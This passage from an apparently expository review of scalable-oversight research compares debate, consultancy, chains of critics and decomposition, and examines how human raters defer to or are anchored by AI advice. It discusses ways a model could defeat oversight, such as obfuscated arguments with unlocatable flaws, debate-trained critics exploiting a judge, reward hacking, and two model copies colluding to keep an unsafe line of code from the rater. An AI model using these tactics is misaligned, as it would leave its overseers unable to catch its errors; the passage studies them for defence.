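| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the easier questions came from reading both cases, though replies may have added a few points on the harder ones. In the same study, one-turn debates led to verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates did. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds did not help model judges.

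This suggests that a rater with a critique could, with fairly little effort, ask a second model for the strongest passages on the other side and skip the long exchange. That may not work best with skilled opponents, though. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose a false statement by the other.

### When the rater can read the source

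If an opposing critic helps mainly by supplying passages, it should help less when the rater can find them unaided. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this with model judges on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three sets, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same material.

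When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge model answered more accurately with debate than without help. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering directly, and it made the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, less accurate on the text-only questions.

Giving the judge the article worked best, and every judge model, however weak, did better reading it than following a debate about it. Khan and colleagues' model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 92.5% with the full story, so debate closed slightly more than 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the source.

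People came much closer, reaching 88% after these short debates, compared with 89% for people who read the full stories in an earlier study. Khan and colleagues regard 89% as a lower limit, because they kept only questions that all the earlier readers had answered correctly. Even so, this is the best evidence that arguments over a source can largely replace reading it. But the judges chose between two answers, one of which was always right, and the researchers had removed ambiguous questions. When a rater judges a real summary, its author and the critic may both have misread the source.

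### When the consultant is usually right

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it might in practice, because a real critic is unlikely to be wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this error rate to represent a worst case in which a model argues for falsehoods whenever people can't detect them.

Their results give a rough idea of how a better consultant would affect accuracy. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have accepted the right answer about 88% of the time when consultants defended it. If these rates held as the consultant became more reliable, accuracy would change as follows.

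| The consultant is right in | Accuracy with the consultant | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 74% | 84% |
| 70% of cases | 80% | 84% |
| 86% of cases | 84% | 84% |
| 95% of cases | 87% | 84% |

With a consultant that is right 95% of the time, debate leads the rater to accept fewer wrong answers but make more mistakes overall. Out of 1,000 cases, the consultant is wrong in 50. The rater accepts about 20 of those wrong answers without an opponent and 8 with one, but debate also leads the rater to reject about 38 more right answers. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should prefer the consultant. A developer who uses the verdicts as rewards might prefer debate, because approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one.

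Kenton and colleagues (2024) looked at this more directly by selecting cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions about an article hidden from the judges, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with the consultant than with a debate. But they found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong (an acceptance gap of roughly zero), so their high accuracy came from the consultant's reliability. With an opponent present, judges did somewhat worse when the first model was right and much better when it was wrong.

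The second view of critiques predicts this pattern. A rater with one reliable model gets good verdicts by deferring to it. Adding an opposing critic makes the rater somewhat less accurate but better at noticing when the model is wrong.

### Raters who already have an opinion

The judges of science-fiction stories had no idea which answer was right before hearing the arguments. By contrast, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with strong views. They asked 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge specific factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, who could cite reference sources.

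Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The advantage of debate was about 15 points among people with mainstream views but under 5 points among sceptics, where it could have been due to chance. In the final version of the study, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put the advantage at 4% to 10%.

Consultants influenced people more strongly than the small change after consultancies suggests. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so readers can calculate how often participants agreed with each.

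| | Agreed before the session | Agreed after the session |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant was right | 62% | 84% |
| The consultant was wrong | 39% | 63% |

Both kinds of consultant gained more than 20 points, but the gap between them went from 23 points before the arguments to 21 afterwards. The consultants changed many people's minds without making them better at telling right claims from wrong ones, which is about the clearest evidence of transferred trust in these experiments. Debate widened the corresponding gap from 26 points to 40.

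Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models, but their evidence is weaker. They collected 507 human judgements on scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

The people who read debates started out worse than chance, so they had more room to improve. The 507 judgements are spread across five experiments, and these percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. If the groups were that small, the difference between final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance. Even 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The debaters had no shared document to quote, which may partly explain the low score, although the topics and participants also differed from those in the story experiments.

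Model judges gave mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer who replaces human judges with models therefore can't assume that debate will help the models too.

### Training models to debate

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed existing models to debate but did not train them to win. Such training could make them better at finding decisive passages or better at fooling the judge.

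Khan and colleagues approximated training by generating several versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate in consultancies. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters improved accuracy, but by much less. So an opponent probably matters more as models become more persuasive, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

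Training models to debate copies of themselves has modestly improved judges' accuracy when the judges cannot see the story being debated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which reviews this research, puts the improvement at about 4%.

In 2026, two groups trained debaters on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Kenton and colleagues had one model propose a solution, a second criticise it and the first reply. They compared this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model grades the answers without an opponent. Debate training led to less *reward hacking*, meaning the model learned fewer ways to earn a high grade without solving the problem. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of such an effect.

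Wells, Velja and colleagues also found that debate training made the proposed solutions more accurate. But the critic in that study learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge came to reject more correct ones. Training an opponent can therefore make one model less able to exploit the judge while teaching the other to exploit it.

Developers can restrict some of these tactics. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so they limited each debater's argument to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues used the same limit in 2026. But a short limit leaves less room for evidence. Both 2026 studies used problems that the judge could read in full, so neither shows what would happen if developers trained opponents to argue about a source that only they can see.

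### When a second critic only adds more claims

A sceptic could object that the critic only gives the rater a second account of the source that they can't check. The experiments with hidden stories answer this objection when debaters have opposed goals and can quote the source, but the objection is stronger when either condition fails.

Two opponents may overlook the same thing. If neither the critic nor the defender notices the sentence about the hospital ship, the defender's failure to produce it will look like confirmation. This is more likely when both are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Khan and colleagues got good results from copies, but they had told each copy which answer to defend, and one of the two answers was always right, so neither copy had to notice unprompted that something was wrong.

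Elasky and Nakasako (2026) tested debate without a guarantee that one debater was right. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse plausible arguments, and reading the debate made this worse. A later study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped with some pairs of models, so the outcome may depend on the models and the format. But a rater who has heard two sides can still easily forget that both may be wrong.

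Critics assigned to oppose each other may also fail to do so. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation of simple debate its assumption that both debaters will argue against each other in good faith. A developer can reward each model for the other's defeat, but that doesn't guarantee they will oppose each other after training. If two copies of a model both favoured approving a piece of unsafe code, neither would point to the dangerous line, and the rater would see a lively argument about something else.

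None of these experiments found models colluding in this way, but several found weak opposition. Khan and colleagues report that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to one line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. Conceding does little harm if the model that concedes is wrong, but if both models share a mistaken belief, the one defending the truth may concede.

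A developer could test for weak opposition by giving a defender critiques known to be invalid and counting how often it produces the passage that refutes each one. This would give the rater the search rate needed in the hospital ship example, but it would not rule out collusion between models that can recognise a test.

Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Some disputes remain open even when both sides have quoted everything relevant and all the quotes are genuine. Suppose the defender of the Los Angeles summary quotes a sentence about the Mercy relieving crowded hospitals, and the critic replies with one stating that the ship would not take coronavirus patients. The rater still has to decide whether "moving people away from coronavirus hotspots" is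 a fair description.

Judges can do well even when a question depends on several passages. Michael and colleagues used only questions that required more than one or two sentences of context, and judges still reached 84% accuracy. But careful readers of the whole story agreed on the answers to those questions. When careful readers would disagree about what a passage means, or about whether an omission matters, a second critic can show the rater what the disagreement is about but can't settle it with another quotation.

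## Critics of critics and division into smaller checks

When a critic and a defender disagree about a passage, a developer could ask another model which is right. The rater would then have to decide whether to believe that model, and yet another model could review its verdict. A rater who could not check the first critic may be no more able to check the last one.

Extra critics can still help despite this regress. In the earlier example with 1,000 summaries, an objection meant a 63% chance of a flaw. If a second critic endorses 90% of valid objections and 30% of invalid ones, its endorsement raises that chance to 84%, the same as when a careful human rater accepts the objection. But the second critic needs a track record as much as the first did, and one that endorses every objection leaves the chance at 63%.

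A chain of critics does more than transfer trust if each level is easier to judge than the one below and a person can judge the last one. The dispute about Yafa could meet both conditions. Checking the summary requires reading the whole story, but if the critic quotes a scene and a second critic objects that it takes place in another year, the rater only needs to check when that scene takes place. If the second critic replies only that the first one misread the story, the rater has a third account of the story but no easier question to answer.

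### Answers without a recognisable critique

Saunders and colleagues compare such a chain to proof systems to explain what it could achieve. Each level changes what the person has to judge.

| Level | An answer is good if | The person judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the person finds no flaw in it | the answer |
| 2 | nobody can produce a critique of it that the person would recognise as valid | critiques |
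| 3 | every critique of it has a flaw that the person would recognise | critiques of critiques |

Complexity theorists call the matching series of problem classes the *polynomial hierarchy*. Most of them believe that each level contains problems that are not in the levels below, although the person's task stays the same size at every level.

A chess player who claims a forced win in two moves is saying that there is a move after which they can give checkmate, whatever the opponent replies. A spectator who recognises checkmate but can't plan ahead can test the claim by watching two experts play it out.

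The theory behind using critics to check other critics assumes that they find any valid critique that exists and that the human who makes the final judgment is always right. A mistake in that judgment can affect every level above it, including the verdict on the original answer. For example, if the human wrongly accepts a critique of a valid critique, the valid critique is rejected and the flawed answer passes.

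In a proof system, the verifier can see the problem, which for a summary would include the source. The comparison with proof systems therefore gives no reason to expect a chain of critics to work for a rater who can't look anything up.

### Judging answers by their best critique

A simple form of debate uses level 2 directly. One model answers, another writes a critique, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique isn't helpful. Saunders and colleagues tested an automated version on their pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, comparing two ways of picking the honest one. In the first, the model directly estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote several critiques of each summary, scored them for helpfulness, and counted the highest score against the summary.

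The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it stayed below the first and seemed to be levelling off. So on this task, training a model on whether critiques look helpful would probably work worse than training it on people's direct judgements of the answers.

Both scores in this test came from a model that had the passage and had learned from labelers' earlier judgements, so no person judged the critiques. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nit-picking over serious objections, and that a severity score might have done better. They also point out that the errors in direct judgements may have come mainly from occasional carelessness, which averages out over enough training data. Critiques should have more of an advantage on tasks where people are fooled in the same way every time, which may not be true of summarizing short passages.

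### Experiments with longer chains

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether higher levels of critique are easier. The researchers gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 for each of five tasks. At the first level, a person answered the question alone. At the second, a different person saw the question and two such answers, wrote a critique comparing them and chose an answer. At the third, another person saw the question, both answers and two critiques, and chose an answer.

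Each verdict at the higher levels takes more work, so the researchers also held votes among people working at the lower levels. By their count, a critique of critiques takes as much total work as five separate answers.

| Accuracy of people judging people | One answer | Vote among five answers | Critique | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
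| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques were on average 16 points more accurate than single answers, but a simple vote among five people achieved about 11.5 of those points. Most of the gain could therefore come from having more opinions. Critiques of critiques were only 1.6 points, or one question in 64, more accurate than a vote among first-level critiques matched for effort.

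The researchers tried a third level of critique on two tasks. It reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes with matching effort.

Some evidence also suggests that the judgements became easier. People at the second level of critique were more confident than people answering alone, and in four of the five tasks they were faster. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. People would also be faster and more confident if they simply went along with the critiques, but they did more than count the earlier verdicts they had seen. Their own verdicts were 3 to 9 points more accurate than a tally of those verdicts.

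Wen and colleagues then replaced the lower levels with a model, using questions most participants found too hard. The model answered, criticised its answers and criticised those critiques, and people judged its output at each stage.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
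| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged the model's answers were much more accurate than people working alone, and slightly more accurate than the model. This is encouraging because the model was better at the task than people working alone. The case for longer chains is weaker, since accuracy fell at the last step in three of the four rows. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per cell, which would give a standard error of about six points, so most of the differences between levels could be chance.

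Models did worse when they filled every role. Across whole datasets, their critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. Wen and colleagues measured how well two small models, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, judged two verdicts when both were right, both were wrong, or only one was right.

| Verdicts the model was judging | Gemma, first critique | Gemma, third level | Qwen, first critique | Qwen, third level |
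|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When the earlier verdicts conflicted, both models were right only about half the time. When both verdicts were wrong, the models almost never recovered, and Gemma became less likely to recover higher up the chain. Each level mostly passed on what it had received, as the regress objection predicts.

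Current models are far more capable, and at least one developer has used a longer chain of critiques. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale training for mathematics in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. But a proof contains the steps a critic needs to check, and Wen and colleagues' participants likewise received the question again at every level, so neither case shows that a chain helps a rater who lacks the source.

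### Dividing the source

A developer can divide the source instead of adding critics, so that each judgement needs only a small part of it. OpenAI did this with books before it studied critiques. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarise short sections, then summarise the summaries, until it had one summary of the book. Raters could judge each later summary against the summaries it was based on. Saunders and colleagues call this a variant of recursive reward modeling.

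Suppose a book has 100,000 words, each summary is a tenth as long as the text it summarizes, and no rater reads more than 1,000 words. There are then 100 summaries of sections, 10 summaries of those, and one summary of the whole book. The last rater reads 1,000 words instead of 100,000. Together the raters read 111,000 words, slightly more than the book, so division makes each person's task smaller without reducing the total.

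The last rater can check whether the final summary matches the ten below it, but has to trust other people's judgement that those ten match the book. That trust has a better basis than trust in a chain of critics, because it ultimately depends on people who read the actual text. It fails if a detail seems unimportant in its own section and matters only in light of a later one. The summary of that section may reasonably leave the detail out, and nobody higher up will know it existed.

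*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a test of *factored evaluation* by researchers working with Ought, a research organisation. Each judge saw only one step of an argument about a film review. Saunders and colleagues describe the results of this and similar early experiments as generally mixed.

Errors accumulate across steps, which is part of the difficulty. If an argument has ten steps and a judge is right about each one 95% of the time, the chance of being right about all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. For 20 steps it is 36%, and for 100 steps it is 0.6%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Under that assumption, a majority vote of three judges is right about each step 99.3% of the time, which raises the chance of being right about all ten steps from 60% to 93%. If all three judges tend to misread the same sentence, the extra votes add little.

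Accumulated errors are a particular problem when the critique is that nothing in the article supports a claim, as in the hospital ship example. This check seems easy to divide, with one rater looking for support in each paragraph, but the critique is valid only if every paragraph lacks it. Suppose the article has 20 paragraphs, none of which supports the claim, and raters mistakenly see support in 5% of such paragraphs. There is then a 64% chance that at least one rater will report support and the valid critique will fail.

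### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate seems to avoid this problem when an opponent can point to the faulty step, because a person then has to judge only that step. But an opponent may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong.

Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The model divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The opponent can use the test to show that there is a false assertion, but to identify it, the opponent would have to find the factor, which can take an impractical amount of computing.

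If the model chose the ranges so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them, a judge who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the false assertion. An honest argument with 1,024 true steps could look the same to the judge, with one side vouching for every step and the other insisting that one must be wrong.

When people debated physics questions, the debater defending the wrong answer could build a long argument whose flaw an equally knowledgeable opponent couldn't find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits the name for this difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who described it in 2020.

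A dispute about who took whom in a short story is unlikely to go this way, because the critic can search the story for the passage. The risk is greater when an answer depends on a long analysis, such as a research report with hundreds of calculations.

### Rules that limit obfuscation

One remedy, used in the 2023 protocol, is to make the first debater write out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Its opponent then names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

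Human judgements vary, so one version asks the first model in the debate to predict them. In an example from the paper, this model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent disputes this, raters consider the question, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The raters need only the relevant text from that study, which the first model must supply.

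The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It depends on how much the conclusion changes when individual judgements change slightly. Even in a favourable case, where the conclusion shifts no more than the judgements do, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements. The formula was written to prove a theorem, and a practical version would have to use far fewer.

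The larger restriction is that the complete argument must exist in a form that a patient person could have checked. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be too long for a model to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens if judges answer some questions wrongly. An honest opponent picks the step that is most clearly wrong, but a dishonest one can pick a sound step that the judge is likely to misjudge. If each of ten sound steps has an independent 5% chance of being misjudged, there is about a 40% chance that a dishonest opponent can exploit at least one of them.

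A second remedy puts the burden on the model that makes the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other model, the estimator, assigns a probability to each smaller claim but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

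In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator could assign each range a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, and it loses.

The protocol errs on the side of caution, so it also rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. The critique of the hospital ship summary seems to be unstable when the critic divides it by paragraph. If the estimator gives each of the 20 paragraphs a 95% chance of lacking support, its error on each is small, but together these errors can make the critique seem probably invalid. The protocol's guarantee against false arguments holds on average over many questions, not for each question.

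### What sampling can catch

Li and colleagues replaced this protocol with one that handles the same kind of problem and gives a guarantee for each individual question. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. The first model lists the supporting papers. Suppose it lists two thirds of all the papers when at most half support the claim. Then at least a sixth of all the papers are falsely listed, so an opponent who picks a listed paper at random has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't support the claim.

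If the model's argument is instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, the opponent can win at once by pointing this out. An argument in which every step must hold is just as fragile, since the one false step could be anywhere.

The debate can go down several levels, such as from a paper to its evidence, and a person judges only the claim at the bottom. With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance of success at each, one run exposes a false claim at least 1 time in 64, and 191 runs raise the chance to 95%. If each claim splits into 99 parts at every level, checking everything would mean judging nearly a million bottom-level claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

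These figures assume a judge who never errs. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of the bottom-level claims, whichever side is right. An honest model then loses 5% of runs, and a dishonest one might lose only 6.4%. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 3,000 runs instead of 191.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single model prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of its methods needs similar stability, meaning the result must hold even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong.

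All of this work treats human judgement as an *oracle*, something that returns an answer to any question. That assumption hides a problem for the rater, who can't judge whether a paper supports a claim without access to the paper. The rater can skip most of the source but needs the part that the final question is about.

### How much the judge has to look up

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how few bits, or single yes-or-no entries, a judge needs to look up in the source and the debate. For a source of a million bits, or about 20,000 words of plain text, looking up around 20 bits is enough for any problem that debate can efficiently decide.

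The judge can read less because one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other gives the location of a mistake. To check a calculation with *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to get the location, then three more to see whether that step follows from its two inputs.

A person needs to read at least a sentence, and often a paragraph, to judge a claim about a story, so the 20-bit figure doesn't predict how much a person would have to read. The result also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake, so it doesn't address the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open question.

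Their proof that the judge can't manage with much less bears more directly on hidden sources. Two versions of Yafa's story could be identical except that soldiers take her father in the first and her mother in the second. One debater argues as an honest debater would if the first version were real, and the other as an honest debater would if the second were. The same exchange, word for word, could then take place over either version. A judge who never looks at the line where the versions differ must give the same verdict both times, and will be wrong about one of them.

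If a program checks the debaters' quotations against the story, the judge doesn't have to. Only one debater can then produce a verified line that names the parent, so the two exchanges are no longer the same.

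## Whether raters check critiques or defer to them

Verified quotes, opposing critics and chains of critics all leave one step to the rater, who has to look at the quoted line or judge the last objection. The rater can skip that step and still accept the critique. A verdict alone rarely shows whether the rater did the check, because raters can come to agree with a critic in three ways.

Raters may have good reason to believe a critique, because its evidence supports it or the critic has a good record (*warranted reliance*). They may defer, accepting the critique because the critic made it. Or they may look into the matter and still end up closer to the critique than its evidence warrants, because they saw it first (*anchoring*). For example, a rater who has just read that soldiers took Yafa's father might search the story for her father, find a scene that seems to fit, and stop there.

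All three produce agreement, so any of them could explain why the labelers in the 2022 experiment edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

### Telling them apart

Researchers can't tell from overall accuracy whether a rater checks critiques or defers to a good critic, so they have to split the results by whether the critic was right, as the acceptance gap does.

The split shows whether raters test critiques, but not whether accepting them untested is reasonable. In the earlier Bayes example, a rater who knows the critic's record can reasonably treat every objection as indicating a 63% chance of a flaw, and this rater's acceptance gap would be zero. To find out whether raters' trust follows the record, researchers would have to vary the critic's reliability, tell the raters, and see whether their trust changes accordingly.

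Asking raters for a judgement before they see the critique also helps, since those who agree with it may already have held that opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when a person's first decision differs from an AI system's advice.

| First decision | Advice | The person keeps the decision | The person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
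| Wrong | Right | incorrect self-reliance | correct AI reliance |

If the first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell from the final decision whether the person relied on it.

Suppose people who initially disagree with the advice switch to it in 70% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Their acceptance gap is the difference, 30 percentage points.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure reliance, reports that the traditional definition includes people who were wrong before they saw the wrong advice and stayed wrong afterwards. A newer definition excludes these people because the advice may have had no effect. Two studies of the same behaviour could therefore report quite different rates of over-reliance.

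*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains how first judgements also let researchers calculate how well a rater could have done by making the best use of both their own judgement and the advice. A rater who falls short of that benchmark has either ignored good advice or given up good judgements of their own.

Neither comparison isolates anchoring, which requires varying whether or when people see the model's view while keeping the rest of the task the same. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts that often had no single right answer, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions chose labels closer to the model's and felt more confident, but they did not work faster. People who accepted suggestions without checking them would probably have saved time, so anchoring seems a better explanation than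 simple deference. Because the task was subjective, the result does not show that the labels got worse.

The pull did distort measurements of the model. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade it, its F1 score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56. A critic's track record could be inflated in the same way if auditors read its objections before reading the source and judging the summary themselves. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what people reveal about themselves in text, avoids this by showing annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. The model still caught some examples that annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

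### An average that hides two effects

Splitting the results of Shi and colleagues' October 2026 study changes its conclusion. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them related to AI safety. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. At least three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as a committee's verdict.

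Committees working without help answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. People had plenty of room to correct the model, because the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

Other raters had one of two kinds of help. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but not Sonnet's confidence in it. Others worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. These raters answered the remaining questions and could edit Gemini's answers.

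| Committee accuracy | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Sonnet's help seems to have made almost no difference to the committees' overall accuracy, which fell by 0.8 points, because two large effects nearly cancelled out. On the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which lowered the average by 5.6 points. On the other 65.3%, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which raised the average by 4.8. With help, the committees corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors and got about 190 more of the other questions right.

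Gemini's help lowered the average by about 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong and raised it by 7.3 on those it got right. People oversee a model to catch its errors, and with this help they caught far fewer. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that the help worked. On one set of detailed plans for household robots, committees without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on the safe plans rose.

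The groups in this comparison may have differed, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not show that they had assigned participants at random. However, a weaker group would have done worse on both kinds of question, and the people with help did better wherever the model was right. The split is also imperfect because it uses the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters.

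The help also consisted of answers and partial answers, whereas a critique gives a reason to doubt an answer. The results are therefore indirect evidence about critics. They show how people respond to a model's advice, and a critique is one kind of advice.

### Persuasion, doubt and anchoring

Some details suggest that deference does not explain the whole fall. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one on a set of questions about deception, and 16% did on a set that compared chatbot replies. These raters did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they couldn't simply follow its preference. More likely, the rationale for the wrong answer persuaded them.

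In one example, a user asks a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fits "my demographic trend". The chatbot replies that the user is statistically less likely to have one, which presumes that the user is male. When the user asks about this, the chatbot says it has no information about the user's gender. All three raters without help recognised this second message as deceptive, but two of the three raters with help chose the opposite answer. Sonnet's rationale for that answer was that the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know the user's gender. The raters could have refuted this from the short conversation in front of them.

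In another example, raters seem to have deferred to the model despite their own doubts. Three raters working without help correctly judged that a trading agent's report was not deceptive. Three others, who read Sonnet's candidate answers, all chose the wrong one and reported less confidence than the first three.

A third example looks more like anchoring. Raters had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. The correct answer is Nicolas Winding Refn, which Gemini got right, but the software did not show its final answer. The three raters saw only smaller questions, some with answers filled in, such as a name and a year of birth. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and named a different wrong director. They can't have deferred to a verdict, since they never saw one. Shi and colleagues picked this example and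 the one about eating disorders from the questions where help had the largest effects, so neither shows how common such cases are.

### Raters who already knew the answer

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported more encouraging results. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a less favorable explanation for some of the gains.

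On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, participants who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the others.

A made-up example shows how well a person can do by deferring to a model only when they don't know the answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 47.5%. The model is right on 70% of the questions the person knows and 70% of those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, their accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. This is better than either the person or the model alone, even though the person didn't find a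 single error by examining what the model wrote. The 9-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions that the person knew and the model got wrong, so it will shrink as models improve.

The message counts are only suggestive, because people may also have sent more messages when a question was harder. And the pattern did not appear on the other task, where participants had only five minutes to consult long stories. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so deferring on unfamiliar questions can't explain the gains there. The story task is more relevant to a rater who hasn't read the source, and the reanalysis does not undermine its result.

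### Two experiments on whether people catch a model's errors

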